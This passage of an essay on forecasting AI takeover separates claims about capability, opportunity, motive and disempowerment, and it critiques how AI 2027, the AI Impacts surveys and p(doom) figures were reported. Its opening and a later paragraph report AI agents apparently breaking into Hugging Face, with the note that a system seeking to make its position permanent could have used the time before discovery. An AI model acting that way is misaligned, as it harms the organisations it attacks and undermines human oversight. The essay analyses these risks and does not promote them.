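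The attack did not come close to disempowering humanity. People discovered what had happened, contained the agents and investigated them. Axios reported in August that OpenAI also paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Governments and companies kept the power to decide what to do next. But OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended, and a system trying to make its position permanent could have used that week.

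## Errors that follow when forecasts run the claims together

People turn to forecasts to learn when an AI takeover might happen or how likely one is, because tests of existing systems can't show either. Readers often mistake a forecast of one claim for a forecast of another, sometimes because a headline writer made the same mistake.

### A date for capability read as a date for takeover

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems outsmart people, take control of the world's decisions and eventually wipe out humanity. The dates they defended as forecasts were for capabilities, such as a "superhuman coder", rather than for the takeover.

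They later moved those dates back. The Irish Examiner reported the change under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article gave new dates for AI that can code on its own (the early 2030s instead of 2027) and for superintelligence (2034), and noted that the new forecast contained no guess about when AI might destroy humanity. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* similarly treated the new dates as a retreat from a prediction of human extinction.

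Kokotajlo and Lifland objected to other mistakes in the coverage. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post, they wrote that they had never been confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2027. That year was their mode, the single most likely year, and several newspapers had compared it with a median from their new model. A mode and a median can differ even within one forecast. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 a 20% chance and 2029 a 15% chance, with the rest spread over later years, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2029.

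Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035, delays of about two and a half and three and a half years. A reader who saw only 2027 and 2034 would think the delay was seven years. The reporters' mistake was partly understandable, since the title named the modal year and the story put the takeover soon after the capability.

To get from a date for capability to a date for takeover, a forecaster needs at least one more number: the chance that a takeover happens in each year after systems become capable of it. Suppose that capability arrives in 2030 and the yearly chance is then 3%. The chance of a takeover by 2040 is

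1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.26, or 26%.

The cumulative probability of takeover passes one half only after about 23 years, so the median date for takeover is 2053. Someone who read the capability forecast as a takeover forecast would expect takeover about 23 years too early.

The yearly chance of takeover can matter more than the date of capability. If capability arrives three years later, the median date for takeover is also three years later, and the chance by 2040 falls to 19%. If instead better safeguards cut the yearly chance to 1%, the median moves to 2099 and the chance by 2040 falls to about 10%. If the yearly chance starts at 3% and halves every year as defences improve, there is no median date, because the total chance never rises above about 6%.

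### A quiet record read as proof of inability

The fact that no AI system has taken over is some evidence that none can, but it can be surprisingly weak evidence. Concluding from it that AI systems must be unable to take over is another case of the exercise fallacy.

Suppose there is an even chance that today's systems are capable of a takeover. If they are, the chance of one is again 3% a year, and if they aren't, it is zero. Five years pass without a takeover. Capable systems would have produced five quiet years with a probability of 0.97⁵, or about 0.86, so the probability that the systems are capable is now

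(0.5 × 0.86) / (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.46.

If the probability that AI systems are capable of taking over starts at 50%, and capable systems would have a 3% chance of doing so each year, five years without a takeover lower that probability only to about 46%. Lowering it to 10% would take about 72 years. If the annual chance were 30%, five years would lower it to 14%. The absence of a takeover is therefore good evidence that no systems are capable, willing and free to act, but poor evidence that none are capable.

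A lack of reported break-ins does not show that AI agents are unable to hack a real company. As of June 2026, nobody had reported AI agents doing so, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the next month. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. There had been no reports in June partly because some earlier incidents had not been made public.

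Anyone who cites a lack of incidents as evidence that AI systems couldn't disempower humanity should say how likely that lack would be if they could. If it would be very likely, it is only weak evidence that they couldn't.

### Short timelines and high probabilities

People also tend to assume that anyone who expects powerful AI soon must think a takeover likely. Surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, show that expectations about timing can change without a change in the estimated risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Collectively, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, yet the median probability that AI would cause human extinction or something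 similarly bad stayed at 5%.

A forecaster who expects capability sooner can still think takeover is less likely. Imaginary forecaster Clara expects capability in 2030 but thinks people will handle it well enough to keep the yearly chance of takeover at 0.1%. Another, David, doesn't expect capability until 2050 but thinks the yearly chance will then be 10%. By 2060, Clara's total chance of takeover is 3% and David's is 65%. Carlsmith also combines a fairly confident forecast of capability (65% for APS systems by 2070) with a low probability of catastrophe (5% by the same year).

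Timelines still affect the probability, because an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. A low probability may also depend on people using the time they have. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some optimists are probably assuming governments will restrict dangerous AI. It would be a mistake to use their optimism as an argument against restricting it.

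A forecast's deadline is easily lost when others repeat it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, only about a third of it, or 3.3 percentage points, would fall before the end of 2029. The "could" in the headline is also ambiguous, since it might mean a 10% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone or a 10% chance that it will do so, which is much more alarming.

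### One name for several outcomes

Researchers often call their overall estimate "p(doom)", the probability of doom, but they don't all mean the same thing by doom. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces the term as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but in a footnote it quotes a definition that covers any existentially catastrophic outcome of AI. A permanent dictatorship that relied on obedient AI could count as doom under the footnote's definition but not the main text's.

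In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave separate estimates for several outcomes. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The table follows the breakdown in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*.

| Outcome | Christiano's 2023 estimate | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
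| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% further deaths; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

A journalist who asked Christiano for his p(doom) could honestly have printed 20%, 22% or 46%. Their sum, 88%, would count some disasters two or three times. Only 11 of the 22 percentage points for takeover are also in his estimate for most humans dying, so he thought about half of takeovers would leave most people alive for at least the first ten years.

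Christiano warned that his numbers changed from day to day and asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. He also assumed that people would try to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, he thought, the 15% chance of a takeover by AI that humans build would be more like 50%.

Christiano's views have changed since. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He sounds more worried about the timing, but without a number it is hard to say how much his views have changed or which of his earlier figures this would replace.

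Even two estimates of the same outcome may not be comparable. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's estimate of human extinction beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50%, with no deadline in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams may seem the most pessimistic, but that depends on how likely he thinks his condition is. If he gave it a 40% chance and thought the risk would otherwise be 5%, his overall estimate would be

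0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31, or 31%.

Readers can also confuse a forecast of a smaller disaster with a forecast of human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths, which is about one person in 8,000, or more than $100 billion in losses. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* turned these 18 judgements into a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm. It also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who gave a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans. NDTV explained that the experts meant a much smaller disaster than Hinton did, but a reader who remembers only the percentages may think they agreed.

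| Who gave the estimate | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| The 272 experts | More than 10% for each of 18 risks | For example, more than a million deaths | Five years | Business as usual |
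| Christiano in 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Ten years from powerful AI | None stated |

### Answers that depend on the wording

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions of a question about extinction to test whether the wording affected the answers. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline.

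| What the question asked about | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing this within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is one kind of disaster that AI advances could cause, so it can't be more likely than all the kinds together. Yet the researchers who answered the narrower question gave the higher median. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the two means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. The 2022 survey, with much smaller groups, also had medians of 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one. Perhaps the mention of losing control helped people picture how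 a disaster would happen.

The medians exaggerate the effect of the wording, though. If many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, a slight shift in opinion can double the median. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent. They also mention a study by Karger and colleagues in which wording mattered far more. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of unlikely events.

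Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for framing its questions around extinction at all. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the results by noting that researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%, so the figure can't have come from worried people being more likely to respond. This is a good reply to doubts about who took part, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about framing, because every version of the question mentioned extinction.

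Questions about capability were even more sensitive to how they were framed. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the researchers gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They suggest, among other explanations, that some people took the question about occupations to be about when employers would actually use the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. If so, those researchers answered a question about capability with a forecast of what employers would do.

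AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question about AI advances rose from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%, so reporting that researchers had become twice as worried would be misleading. Across all three versions, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The expected date for machines that can do every task became earlier again, moving to 2042, and the date for every occupation was 2098.

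AI Impacts received replies from about a tenth of the researchers it contacted. It also thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journal it recruits from. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't reflect the events of 2026.

Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment and still worry more, day to day, about false information.

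The effect of wording is harder to measure when different groups answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question with the word "unimpeded" added. The median answer was between 40% and 60%. Some of the difference from the AI Impacts survey may come from that word, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most researchers, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

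Repetition can also make a figure look better supported than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their answers, around 10%, probably repeat the published polls of experts, so they don't independently support the researchers' estimates.

### Why forecasts of capability are hard to check

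If someone forecasts that no AI takeover will happen by 2040, people can check in 2040. A forecast that no AI system will be able to take over by 2040 is harder to check, because it is about what would happen if a system tried. If none tries, no event will prove the forecast right or wrong. A single failed attempt wouldn't settle it either, since a system that would usually succeed can still fail once.

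AI Impacts also asked counterfactual questions about when particular tasks will become feasible. It called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, and asked researchers to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to. Forecasts about folding laundry can still be checked, because some laboratory will eventually build the robot and show that it works, but no responsible laboratory will demonstrate a takeover.

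A capability forecast is also impossible to check if it doesn't say exactly what the system must be able to do. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to infer parts of what the company meant before considering whether it would happen. It interprets powerful AI as AI that can automate AI research and development fully or almost fully. Without such a definition, Anthropic and its critics could each claim in 2027 to have been right.

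The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and experienced forecasters, asking specific questions with numerical answers, and later measures how accurate they were. According to Insider.gr, it asked for the probability of an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. People could check whether such a disaster had happened, but the question can't replace one about takeover, because AI systems might take over without killing nearly that many people, and terrorists could use AI to kill more without any system seeking power.

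Forecasts of the worst outcomes are hard to confirm. Nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction, and people who had lost power could see only that the loss had lasted so far, not that it was permanent.

### The case for a single number

There are still good reasons to ask for one overall probability, and Grace gives two in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and even rough numbers from researchers show that this is false. Second, every AI policy depends on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. Grace doesn't claim that the numbers are very reliable.

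A single estimate can also cover routes to disaster that nobody has thought to list, and it avoids the multiple stage fallacy. For some purposes it doesn't have to be precise. Another commenter on Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for much the same response, because in either case people should try to make the risk many times smaller.

This is persuasive about whether to act, but less helpful for deciding what to do. A government that hears only "10%" can't tell whether to pay for better computer security or for research into how training shapes a system's goals.

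### Questions to ask separately

A forecaster can ask about each claim in turn, with a date and a condition. The dates and thresholds below are only examples.

| Question | Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2035, will there be an AI system that would succeed in most attempts to take over, given open internet access and the defences of the time? | Capability | Perhaps only the judgement of a panel chosen in advance, from tests of separate skills |
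| If so, will such a system have that access by the end of 2036, with no safeguard that would reliably stop it? | Opportunity | Access records and testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| If so, will it try to take over within the next ten years? | Motive | Logs and investigations, though these could miss a well-hidden attempt |
| If it tries, will people be unable to overrule it ten years later? | Actual disempowerment | What happens when people try to overrule it, though even ten years doesn't prove permanence |
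| If none of this leads to a takeover, will people have lost the power to decide their future in some other way by 2060? | Actual disempowerment by another route | Whether governments and voters can still change course |

Extinction needs a further question, because even an unprecedented global disaster could leave survivors, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

Suppose a forecaster answers the first four questions with 40%, 50%, 20% and 60%. Her probability of a takeover by this route is

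0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

If her answer to the fifth question is 5%, the other routes add about 4.9 percentage points, and she can publish a total of about 7%. If the panel then decides that a capable system already exists, her 40% becomes 100% and the 2.4% becomes 6%, provided her other answers stay the same. Someone who thinks she is too trusting about motives can replace her 20% with 60% and keep the rest, tripling her original 2.4% to 7.2%.
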